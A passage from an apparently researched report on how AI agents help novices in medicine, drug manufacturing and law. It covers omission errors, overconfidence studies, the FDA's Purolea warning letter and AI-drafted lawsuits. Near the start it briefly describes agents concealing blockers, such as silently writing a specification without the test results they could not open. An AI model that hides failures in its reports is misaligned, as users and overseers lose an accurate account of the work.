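All five models that Gringras could compare left more out of their answers to patients than to doctors. The average difference was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4 with one AI grader and 0.22 with another. The wording and some clinical details also differed between the two versions, so the gap doesn't reflect credentials alone. Gringras designed the cases to make a model's caution clash with the patient's needs, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Claude's caution in the alprazolam case is defensible, since a ten-day taper is too short to be safe.

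A refusal like this is less dangerous than an agent never mentioning a requirement, because a newcomer has no warning that the requirement was left out. Claude told the patient, "I won't give you a self-taper schedule", so the patient knew to look elsewhere.

Agents both do the work and describe it, so they can leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section on "blocker deception".

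An experienced programmer might notice that an agent never used one of the files it was given. But if an agent couldn't open a supplier's test results and wrote the ingredient specification without them, a founder who had never seen a proper specification would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Confidence without competence

Newcomers could protect themselves by getting help with tasks beyond their ability, but only if they recognize those tasks. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test and required them to consult GPT-4o on every one. On average, participants got 12.98 right, about three more than people without AI in an earlier study, but believed they had got 16.50 right.

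Before starting, the participants expected to get an average of 15.96 of the 20 problems right with AI. Working through the problems, several of which they got wrong, didn't make them any more doubtful. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.82 correct answers but guessed 15.34.

People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. That fits what happened at IG, where the technology specialists were highly capable with AI tools, according to Candelon and Bojinov. Being good with AI doesn't seem to help people notice when they lack knowledge of the subject, and it may make them bolder.

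Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the published version of the study covers two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom worked without AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so participants had a reason to think about how well they had done. Most of those with AI still rarely sent it more than one message per question, and they often copied in the problem and accepted the answer it gave.

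In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from AI models with explanations of varying length, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants, like newcomers to a regulated field, didn't know the subjects well enough to judge the content. If length has a similar effect outside the experiment, a newcomer would find a 200-page set of factory procedures more convincing than a short one, even if it were no more accurate.

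A model's internal probabilities roughly indicate how likely its answer is to be right, but users normally don't see them. When the researchers in the experiment reworded the model's explanations to match these probabilities, for example by opening with an expression of doubt when the probability was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording can't do much about omissions, because an explanation can't express doubt about a requirement it never mentions.

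*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a plausible reason for the overconfidence. People normally start checking their work when it feels difficult, and instant, fluent answers remove that feeling, especially for novices. Before AI agents, a founder who tried to write a validation plan would soon have got stuck, which would have been a good reason to call a consultant. When an agent produces the plan in ten minutes, the founder no longer gets that warning.

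GPT-4o and the older models in these two experiments made many mistakes that current models would avoid. Someone who expects 16 or 17 correct answers out of 20 isn't overconfident if the AI gets 19, so overconfidence may shrink on tasks like these just because the models have improved. But the remaining errors will be rarer, and people check less carefully for things they hardly ever find.

### Whether better models will close the gap

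Most of this evidence is open to the objection that the models tested are out of date. By late 2026, models could do a great deal of professional work alone. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates ordinary computer software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. In OpenAI's demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra filled in a US income tax return and formatted a legal document. It also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised the next models as producing professional work that matches industry standards.

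These scores measure how well a model does when it receives the whole task, but a novice using the same model can get very different results. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models working alone identified 94.9 percent of conditions, about 60 percentage points more than the people using them. Perfect medical knowledge would have raised the models' own score by only about five points. To close the gap between the models and their users, models would have to get better at drawing information out of people and giving them answers they can use.

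Even trained professionals miss much of the benefit of AI help. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US doctors each wrote plans for six of the medical cases, some with AI and some without. The AI was GPT-5.4, a 2026 model and the most recent in any of the trials described here. Doctors with access to it did better than doctors limited to conventional resources, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

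This is the best argument for the objection. If people make the AI's work worse by editing it, a novice might do better to hand over the whole job and change nothing. That is probably already true for some paperwork, if the agent can see all the relevant facts. The developers at IG might have got better grades that way too. On this view, novices catch up with professionals by leaving the work to the agent.

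A novice could also ask a second AI to review the first one's advice. Wu and colleagues found that this could reduce potential harm, as long as a strong model did the final review. Combining models from different companies worked better than having one company's models review their own work, presumably because models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes. Explicitly asking general-purpose models for complete advice also helped. A newcomer can do both without knowing anything about the field, so omission errors may well become much less common.

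Handing over the job seems less likely to help when it depends on facts that only the newcomer has. An agent can't smell a contaminated mixing tank or notice that a worker skips the cleaning step on Fridays. It could ask, and good agents increasingly should, but the newcomer has to understand the question and answer reliably. Someone also still has to do the hands-on work after the agent has explained it, and the laboratory trial gives little reason to think that participants lacked only an explanation.

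Benchmarks don't test whether a newcomer can identify the right task, because the task they set is already correctly defined. An agent might correctly fill in an income tax return for someone who sells furniture online, but the seller could still be in trouble for never having collected sales tax. An accountant would probably have asked about it. Whether an agent asks depends on how its developer trained it and what the seller mentioned, but the agent would get full marks either way on a test that scores only the income tax return.

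## Drug manufacturing with procedures written by AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the drug maker that relied on AI-written procedures, skipped process validation, much like the furniture seller who files a perfect income tax return but never collects sales tax. How much that omission matters depends on what a drug factory's other controls can detect.

### What each control prevents

A firm that wants to make antacid tablets under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) first writes specifications, the limits that ingredients and finished tablets have to meet. For example, each tablet might have to contain between 475 and 525 milligrams of the active ingredient. Without a specification, a manager who wants to ship a doubtful batch can always decide that it is good enough.

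The firm also writes a master production record, which sets out the ingredients, quantities, equipment and steps for making a batch. For each batch, workers record what they did. These records stop the recipe from changing between shifts and help the firm trace a bad tablet to its cause. Workers must follow the written procedures and justify any departure from them, according to BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026).

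Ingredients can be bad before production starts. Suppliers usually send a certificate with their own test results, but these may be wrong, so the firm has to confirm the identity of each ingredient with its own test and check from time to time that the supplier's results are reliable. It also tests samples of each finished batch, including for harmful microbes where necessary.

Testing a sample from each batch can miss many defective tablets. The FDA uses the example of a batch of 2 million tablets. If one tablet in 1,000 has the wrong dose, that batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 90 percent of the time (0.999^100). Even if one tablet in 100 is bad, the sample will include no bad tablets about 37 percent of the time.

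Process validation addresses this weakness. The firm typically makes several batches under normal conditions, samples them more heavily than usual, and shows that settings such as mixing time reliably produce tablets within specification. If five minutes of mixing leaves most of the active ingredient at the bottom of the tank, validation should reveal it before anyone buys a tablet. After that, the firm needs small samples mainly to confirm that the process still works. A firm that skips validation has little evidence beyond those small samples that its process works at all.

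The quality unit can veto any of this, so that people under pressure to ship don't judge their own work. In a very small firm, though, the owner may both run production and act as the quality unit.

### The inspection in Livonia

From 28 to 30 October 2025, FDA investigators visited Purolea, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. According to the warning letter FDA sent on 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the investigators found insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several parts of the factory. The manufacturing area's docking bay door opened directly to the outdoors.

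The firm had released finished products without testing them for microbes. It hadn't adequately tested its ingredients for identity, purity or strength, and it trusted suppliers' certificates without checking whether they were reliable. Some of the ingredients were at high risk of contamination with a substance, its name redacted by the FDA, that has caused fatal poisonings around the world. The quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before the drugs were released.

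Two of Purolea's products, "Dermveda Extra Strength Shingles Relief" and "Dermveda Extra Strength Ultra Genital Herpes Relief", lacked FDA approval and should not have been on sale even if the factory had been clean. The firm labelled them as homeopathic, but US law does not exempt homeopathic drugs from approval or from the manufacturing rules. The FDA was especially concerned because shingles and genital herpes are serious conditions. Someone who relies on an unproven shingles remedy may put off seeing a doctor, and that delay can do harm even if the product contains nothing dangerous.

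Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create its specifications, procedures and master production or control records to comply with FDA rules. When they pointed out that it had distributed drugs without process validation, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the agent "never told you it was required". The quoted words are from the FDA's letter, which addresses the owner and only paraphrases the firm's reply. Hubmayr, in *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, turns that paraphrase into a direct quotation from the company.

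Purolea agreed to stop making and distributing drugs. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, a short commentary from the ECA, a European manufacturing-practice association, concludes that the deficiencies therefore had no further consequences. This seems premature, because unexpired products were still in distribution. The FDA asked the firm to explain how it would verify that these products met their specifications, which is hard to do for drugs it never properly tested.

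### Why the agent's silence is no excuse

The FDA based its findings on existing federal drug manufacturing regulations. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This rule applies whether an employee, a consultant or an AI agent wrote the draft. Purolea broke it by failing to review the AI's documents for accuracy and compliance. The missing process validation violated a separate rule, 21 CFR 211.100, which covers production and process controls.

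AI drafting is still allowed, as both the law firm DLA Piper, in *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), and the lawyer Kalie Richardson, interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), note. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, the FDA requires "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

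The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that reliance on AI is not a defence. Whether a firm has broken CGMP depends on its methods, not on what the owner knew. This is harsh on someone who honestly tried to comply, but if ignorance were an excuse, the firms that knew least would have the best defence, and firms would have little reason to ask an agent what it had left out. The FDA similarly holds a firm responsible for its drugs whatever agreement it has with a contractor.

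It's less clear whether the FDA also expects firms to validate the AI. DLA Piper thinks the letter is consistent with the principle in the agency's January 2025 draft guidance that firms must validate AI for its intended use. However, BioPharm International notes that the draft guidance isn't about manufacturing documents and isn't in force. Richardson observed that the FDA concentrated on what the AI produced and "did not touch the inputs". In the letter, the FDA asks only for human review, so a firm with a competent quality unit could apparently use any chatbot.

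### Review by people who don't know the rules

Requiring human review makes sense for a firm that has someone able to do it. An experienced quality manager would probably notice at once if AI-written procedures left out validation. Richardson thought that at Purolea "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong".

If the owner of such a firm reads and signs every page, the procedures remain just as incomplete. The signature may even make them look better to a buyer or an inspector. The FDA's letter requires an "authorized" reviewer, and an owner can authorise anybody. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that a different rule, 21 CFR 211.25, does require staff to have the education, training and experience for their jobs. Using an unqualified reviewer therefore also breaks the rules, but someone who knows the rules has to notice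 the violation.

The FDA evidently saw this problem at Purolea. It advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation and check that any corrections work before the firm tries to settle its compliance status with the agency. A consultant would provide the knowledge the firm lacked, but would also bring back much of the expense that a newcomer hopes to avoid by using AI. The advice also came after customers had bought the drugs.

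Several people in the industry have suggested how to make the review more than a formality. The BioPharm International article, written by a quality specialist at the drug company Takeda and the founder of an AI company, recommends collecting approved source documents before asking AI for a draft, checking the draft against them, and not relying on AI for the document's factual or procedural basis. A firm that followed this advice would be much less likely to repeat Purolea's mistake. But the recommended sources include the firm's validation report, and someone who has never heard of process validation won't notice if it is missing.

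Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), says staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of their quality documents. Inspectors could find this a useful test. Someone who understands the process can explain why a mixing step lasts fifteen minutes and show the data behind it. AI could coach an owner who doesn't understand the process to give a good explanation, but any data it supplied for tests that nobody ran would be fabricated.

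Drapeau would test directly whether reviewers can spot a made-up reference or an altered fact under normal time pressure. A firm would have to repeat the assessment if it changed the AI system, the version or the task. Drapeau's examples are mostly errors in what the AI wrote, but the same method would work for omissions. An examiner could remove process validation from a complete set of procedures and see whether the reviewer noticed. Purolea would have failed that test, by its own account. Testing reviewers is probably the most promising of the suggestions for small firms, but an outsider would have to set the test, because a firm that doesn't know about validation won't think to remove it.

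Competent reviewers can also approve bad AI output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari, describes a European drug company that used AI to rate the risk of deviations (departures from normal procedure). The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as low or medium, including some that should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it scored the event as less serious.

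Bhandari's story is one adviser's account of an unnamed client, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But it shows why checking documents one at a time may not be enough, even in a firm that has a quality team and takes its work seriously.

### Did the agent mislead the firm?

Hubmayr, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, attributes the case mainly to automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully when it looks authoritative. On this view, Purolea tried to comply but gained false confidence from the AI's polished procedures. This explanation fits experimental findings on omission errors and novices.

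Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, takes almost the opposite view, arguing that Purolea had no functioning quality unit and that all the problems with AI followed from this. Even a perfectly designed agent would have been drafting documents for a firm with nobody to review them and no system for putting them into use. The argument is strong, although Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software and stands to benefit from the advice to get a real quality system before using AI.

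In September 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter, *Happy Farm Botanicals, Inc* (2026), to a Maryland company that had insects and leaves in its drug factory. The company had also failed to test the identity of its ingredients or establish that its suppliers' test results were reliable. Anyone should know without an AI agent's help that insects and leaves don't belong in a drug factory. The FDA did not attribute the testing failure to AI, and small drug makers evidently can make that mistake without it.

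But Nichols goes too far in claiming that the AI didn't fail Purolea. If the firm asked for everything it needed to comply with FDA rules, an agent that never mentioned process validation did the job badly. The lack of a working quality unit explains only why nobody caught the agent's omission.

The firm's explanation may be sincere, but an owner facing FDA investigators has an obvious reason to blame the software, and the FDA's letter doesn't show that anyone checked the explanation against the chat records. Process validation is a basic and well-publicised requirement, and an agent asked to list a drug maker's main duties would probably have included it. Perhaps the firm asked for one document at a time and never asked for such a list, or perhaps the agent did mention validation in a long answer that nobody read to the end.

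The missing quality unit explains much more of the letter than AI does. At most, AI explains the validation gap and why the firm thought its paperwork was in order. That belief could still matter a good deal, because a firm with no quality unit and no AI might have had no written procedures, an obvious sign even to the owner that it wasn't ready to make drugs.

Purolea's other failings also made it easy to catch, because an investigator who sees insects and an open loading door has good reason to inspect everything else closely. A tidier firm with the same knowledge gap and polished documents might have passed a short inspection.

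### Whether Purolea would have made drugs anyway

The FDA doesn't say when Purolea started using AI, so it is impossible to tell whether AI brought the firm into drug manufacturing. The firm may have been selling the same products for years with worse documents or none, in which case AI only changed its paperwork. If it made its first drug after an agent had written the procedures, the case that AI enabled its entry would be much stronger. The dates on its oldest batch records and its first drug listing would largely settle this.

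The agency also redacted what appears to be the name of the agent. Richardson guessed that it was an ordinary commercial product, not a system built for the firm. Nobody outside the firm and the FDA seems to know what instructions the agent received, whether it could look up current regulations, or whether it asked any questions about the factory. What the developer could have done depends heavily on these details. If the agent left validation out of a complete compliance plan, its developer could probably fix that with better training, but it is harder to fault an agent that was asked only for a cleaning procedure and wrote it correctly.

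It isn't clear how bad the documents were. Richardson called them "completely inaccurate", but the FDA doesn't identify any false statements in them. Its letter describes procedures that the firm failed to review and a requirement that the firm had never heard about. The FDA faulted the quality unit for not ensuring that procedures were "established or followed", so the AI's procedures may have been bad, or some may have been quite good and the staff may have ignored them.

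The letter mentions no injured customer and no test that found contamination in a finished product, but this is weak reassurance because the firm didn't do the tests that would have found it. Purolea's work was clearly worse than a competent manufacturer's, and the problem went well beyond missing paperwork. Nobody can say whether Purolea would have done better work without AI.

### Letters since April

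The Purolea letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients. Morgan Lewis says the earlier ones were about whether AI products were medical devices that the agency should regulate. This was the first about a company's use of AI to comply with manufacturing rules.

It still seemed to be the only one in early December 2026. Recent round-ups from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society mostly cover familiar failures. For example, *Warning letters target OOS investigations, testing violations* describes poor investigations of failed tests and a Chinese manufacturer that didn't test the sterility of products labelled as sterile.

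This doesn't show that the practice is rare. According to the FDA, Purolea told its investigators about the AI agents. A procedure written by AI looks the same as one written by a consultant, and a company that has read about Purolea may decide not to mention that it used AI. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily protect the company, because investigators can find missing validation without knowing who wrote the procedures, but it would make it hard to count how many companies are doing this.

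### Europe's draft ban

In July 2025, European regulators proposed a much stricter rule in a draft of Annex 22, a new part of the EU's manufacturing guidelines for medicines. *Annex 22*, available from PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectorates, would bar large language models from "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other uses, staff with adequate qualifications and training would have to make sure that the output is suitable.

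Whether the draft annex would have stopped Purolea depends mainly on whether drafting a specification is a critical use. The draft never mentions AI agents, as Drapeau notes, but its ban on large language models in critical uses would cover an agent built on one. A wrong specification can lead to a bad drug, but a company could argue that the draft specification affects nothing until a person approves it. The annex's own example of a critical use is a model that predicts or classifies data, which suggests that the annex is mainly aimed at systems that inspect tablets or sort test results.

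Purolea's use of AI would have been forbidden if drafting is critical, and otherwise the firm would have needed a qualified person to take responsibility. Requiring a qualified person is a clearer standard than requiring an "authorized" one, but a firm that doesn't know the American rules could just as easily not know the European ones.

The draft also requires a firm that tests an AI model less because a person reviews its output to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual job. The firm must keep records of the reviews and may have to check every output. In principle, these requirements would expose a reviewer who approved everything.

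Other parts are poorly suited to new firms. For instance, a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but a new firm has no earlier process to measure, and Drapeau doubts that many established companies have ever measured how often their staff make mistakes. Firms must also control changes to a model, but the developer of a commercial model can update it without telling them.

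The final version may not keep the ban. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Bhandari, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many respondents opposed prohibiting particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on how companies might use generative AI safely. Its questions to experts, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included whether human oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of oversight and technical safeguards would be sufficient.

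Annex 22 was still a draft in early November. In June, the EMA expected to publish the final version in early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026).

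## Self-represented litigants who file with AI

Law is the best field for finding out whether AI brings in newcomers and how well they do. People in the United States can sue on their own behalf without a licence, so someone with an AI-drafted complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) can file it the same day. The court then records whether they had a lawyer, what the case was about and how it ended. By contrast, nobody knows how many drug makers have AI write their procedures.

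Amateurs are also less dangerous in court than in a drug factory. A litigant usually has to get a bad complaint past a judge before winning anything, whereas Purolea was already selling its products when the FDA inspected the factory.

### Twice as many plaintiffs without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. It also matched cases from 54 of the 94 federal districts to 46 million docket entries, which record every motion, response, order and hearing.

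The table gives their main results. Case numbers are for fiscal years, which end in September. For the last column, they ran a random sample of 200 complaints per calendar year through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text.

| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year on average | about 11% | 0.1% |
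| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

In early 2026, 18 percent of the sampled complaints contained AI text. In a second set of court records, the self-represented share was higher, at about 14 percent before AI and 19.9 percent in 2025, but it rose by about as much as in the first set.

Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy counted an average of 19,705 self-represented plaintiffs a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Defendants have to respond to a lawsuit, but plaintiffs choose to file one, so a rise among plaintiffs is much stronger evidence that new people are entering the field.

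The researchers also divided 86 types of case into two groups, according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. The "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure, employment discrimination and consumer credit, and the "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. Self-representation rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. This would make sense if AI mainly makes drafting easier, because a civil rights complaint is largely an account of what happened to somebody, while a patent case needs expert witnesses and months of exchanging evidence. Still, anything that pushed people to sue without a lawyer would probably show up most in the types of case where self-representation was already common.

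Shah and Levy use a simple model to explain who files. People compare the expected payout with a lawyer, minus the lawyer's fee, to the (usually smaller) payout they could get alone, minus the dollar value of their own effort. If neither amount is positive, they don't file. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and a claim would bring in $3,000 with a lawyer or $1,000 without one. If writing the complaint takes $1,500 worth of effort, the person doesn't sue. If AI cuts the effort to $300, suing alone is worth $700 and the person becomes an entrant.

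AI can also lead people who would have hired a lawyer to represent themselves. In the model, a lawyer is worth hiring if the fee p is no more than V, which is the increase in the expected payout plus the effort saved. If AI lowers V by a, everyone whose V was between p and p + a represents themselves instead. The self-represented share then rises by roughly a × f(p), where f(p) measures how many litigants were close to indifferent about hiring a lawyer.

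Self-represented plaintiffs add to the total number of cases only if they would not otherwise have sued. If most of the new ones would otherwise have hired lawyers, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen a lot. Shah and Levy found it roughly flat. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000 per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while cases from self-represented plaintiffs rose by about 2,300. Even if all 1,000 became self-represented cases, they would account for less than half of the increase. More plaintiffs could have switched, though, if new cases with lawyers replaced some of those lost.

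### More work for courts, much the same results

By the second quarter of 2025, a typical self-represented case had 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of self-represented cases also grew, so the total number of these early entries per court rose by 158 percent. Entries in cases with lawyers rose too, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, perhaps because lawyers also use AI.

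Docket entries are a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling notice counts the same as a hundred-page motion. Shah and Levy found that cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic, so judges seem to be keeping up so far. Congress sets the number of judges and has authorised few new ones since 1990.

Results have changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, and outright wins stayed below 1 percent. The small rise in dismissals suggests that AI did not mainly bring in hopeless cases, while the continued rarity of wins suggests that it did not make amateurs as good as lawyers.

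### Complaints that look AI-written

These results combine people who used AI with people who didn't. Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab, tried to separate the two groups using 12,842 complaints filed by self-represented litigants from 2018 to 2025. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a broad category called "other statutory", where self-representation had risen most.

The method relies on three features of AI prose: more even sentence lengths, more of the words that chatbots overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose ranks averaged roughly the 75th percentile or higher. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the useful figure is the increase in the share of flagged complaints since then.

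That increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely, but only 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. The first figure rises to 15.4 with a looser cut-off and falls to 10.3 with a stricter one. The share of complaints that scored high on all three features rose from 2.1 to 8.3 percent, which is hard to explain by ordinary changes in writing style.

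The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others, but they did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. About 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered the complaint, compared with 39 percent of the others.

Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent of the cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 percent for other plaintiffs. The first figure reflects only three wins in 47 cases, so the comparison is very weak evidence of whether AI helps or hurts a plaintiff's chance of winning.

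The gap in dismissals is better evidence, but it may exaggerate the harm. AI use grew quickly, so the flagged complaints are probably newer on average. Many of the newest cases are still open, and those that have ended are disproportionately quick dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort the results. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by following each case for 180 days, and they found only a small rise in dismissals.

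The method also picks out the most obvious AI text. Someone who pastes a chatbot's draft unchanged is likely to be flagged, while someone who rewrites it around the facts of their own case may end up in the comparison group. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how carefully people used AI.

However, an AI-drafted complaint might still fail because it lacks facts. A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and citing more law doesn't make up for missing ones. A chatbot can supply the law, but it has to get the facts of a firing from the plaintiff, who may not know which details to mention. Patients have the same trouble when they describe their symptoms to a chatbot.

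Cohen-Sasson also suggests that easier drafting lets people file weaker cases, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users. Writing a complaint without AI gave people time to reconsider, and a lawyer might have told them they had no case. The data can't show which of these explanations matters most.

### Why estimates of AI use differ

Estimates of the share of complaints written with AI's help range from about 14 to 72 percent, mostly because researchers examined different sets of complaints. Shah and Levy's estimate of 18 percent covers early 2026 and includes complaints by lawyers, and the public archive they sampled has few complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson's estimate of 13.9 percent covers only self-represented plaintiffs, but it is an average over nearly three years, starting when few people used ChatGPT for legal work.

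The highest reported rates of AI use in filings come from state courts, which hear more than 90 percent of US cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California. Among self-represented plaintiffs there, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026). These figures exclude debt collection cases. Santa Clara County includes much of Silicon Valley, so its residents probably use AI more than most Americans.

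The choice of detector also matters. By changing one detector's settings, the Stanford team got estimates of AI use ranging from 10 to 98 percent for the same set of complaints. It calibrated its own estimates with filings that cited invented cases, because it could be confident that someone had used AI in those.

Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms probably explain little of the 18 percent they reported. Pangram may also have missed a lot of AI text, because the Stanford team found that existing detectors did poorly on court filings without extensive tuning. The true share for federal courts in 2026 is probably higher than 18 percent, and much higher among people without lawyers.

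### Debt, politics or AI

None of this proves that AI caused the rise in lawsuits. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group without it, and they say they don't claim to identify a causal effect. They nevertheless call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, and critics have objected.

Georgetown Law's unsigned *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship fits the data at least as well. It dates the upturn to 2021, before ChatGPT, and notes that US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, with more people behind on car loans and credit cards. Someone who can't pay a $2,000 card bill can't afford a lawyer. The "simple" cases also tend to involve poorer people, whereas patent owners can usually afford representation.

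Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts made much the same argument, in places almost word for word, in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, so the two are best treated as one objection. He noted that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession, while the Georgetown response gives a rise of 42 percent from 2008 to 2012. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both show that self-representation can increase without AI.

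Two trends weaken the case that debt explains the new self-represented plaintiffs. People who fall behind on their debts usually end up in court as defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship might also lead people to sue a lender or an employer, but that should have raised the share of self-represented plaintiffs who qualify for a fee waiver. Cohen-Sasson found that the share with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. This doesn't rule out hardship, because some plaintiffs may be unable to afford a lawyer but still earn too much for a waiver.

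Diane Robinson, another researcher at Tashea's organisation, also has doubts about the economic explanation. Civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. She told Law360, in *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, that nothing in the economy explained the increase in contract cases, though court administrators don't know whether AI does. Companies bring many of these cases to collect debts, so the increase may not involve amateurs at all.

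The Georgetown response also gives a political explanation. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70 percent of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on these agencies may now sue for themselves. This could explain some of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4 to 14.5 percent by September 2024, under the previous administration.

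Australia has seen a similar rise, which American politics is unlikely to explain. Its Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings by self-represented litigants in the year to June 2026, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures don't link the increase to AI.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. None would take the cases, so father and son used AI to write the complaints. Zhong told Law360 that AI had helped him win several procedural victories, including partly defeating a motion to dismiss. He would have had great difficulty filing without AI, though a Google manager is not a typical litigant.

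In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants asking the court to make the government decide applications that had been waiting for months or years. Shah and Levy found that applicants had shared instructions online for writing these petitions with AI. One of them, who admitted knowing nothing about law, had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. AI surely helped, but many of these people might have filed there anyway, because the court had a reputation for speed and anyone could copy the petition.

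AI probably caused a good part of the national increase, though nobody can yet say how much. It explains the timing, the surge in plaintiffs and the AI text in the complaints better than debt or politics does.

A courthouse survey could ask new plaintiffs whether they had used AI, whether they had looked for a lawyer first, and when they decided to sue. Researchers could test the debt explanation by linking the plaintiffs' names to credit records. They might also learn from chat logs whether people had decided to sue before they asked a chatbot, but AI companies would have to share very private conversations.

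A randomised trial would be more convincing. Researchers could offer a good AI drafting tool to half the people who call a legal advice line, then compare how many in each half sue. The other half could still use ChatGPT, so the trial would measure only the effect of better AI help.

Stanford researchers are preparing real-world trials with the Los Angeles Superior Court, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). They will test AI checks for errors, referrals to legal help and redesigned notices. The trials should show whether this help lets tenants participate more fully in their cases. But tenants facing eviction are defendants, so the trials can't determine whether AI leads people to sue.

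### Invented citations

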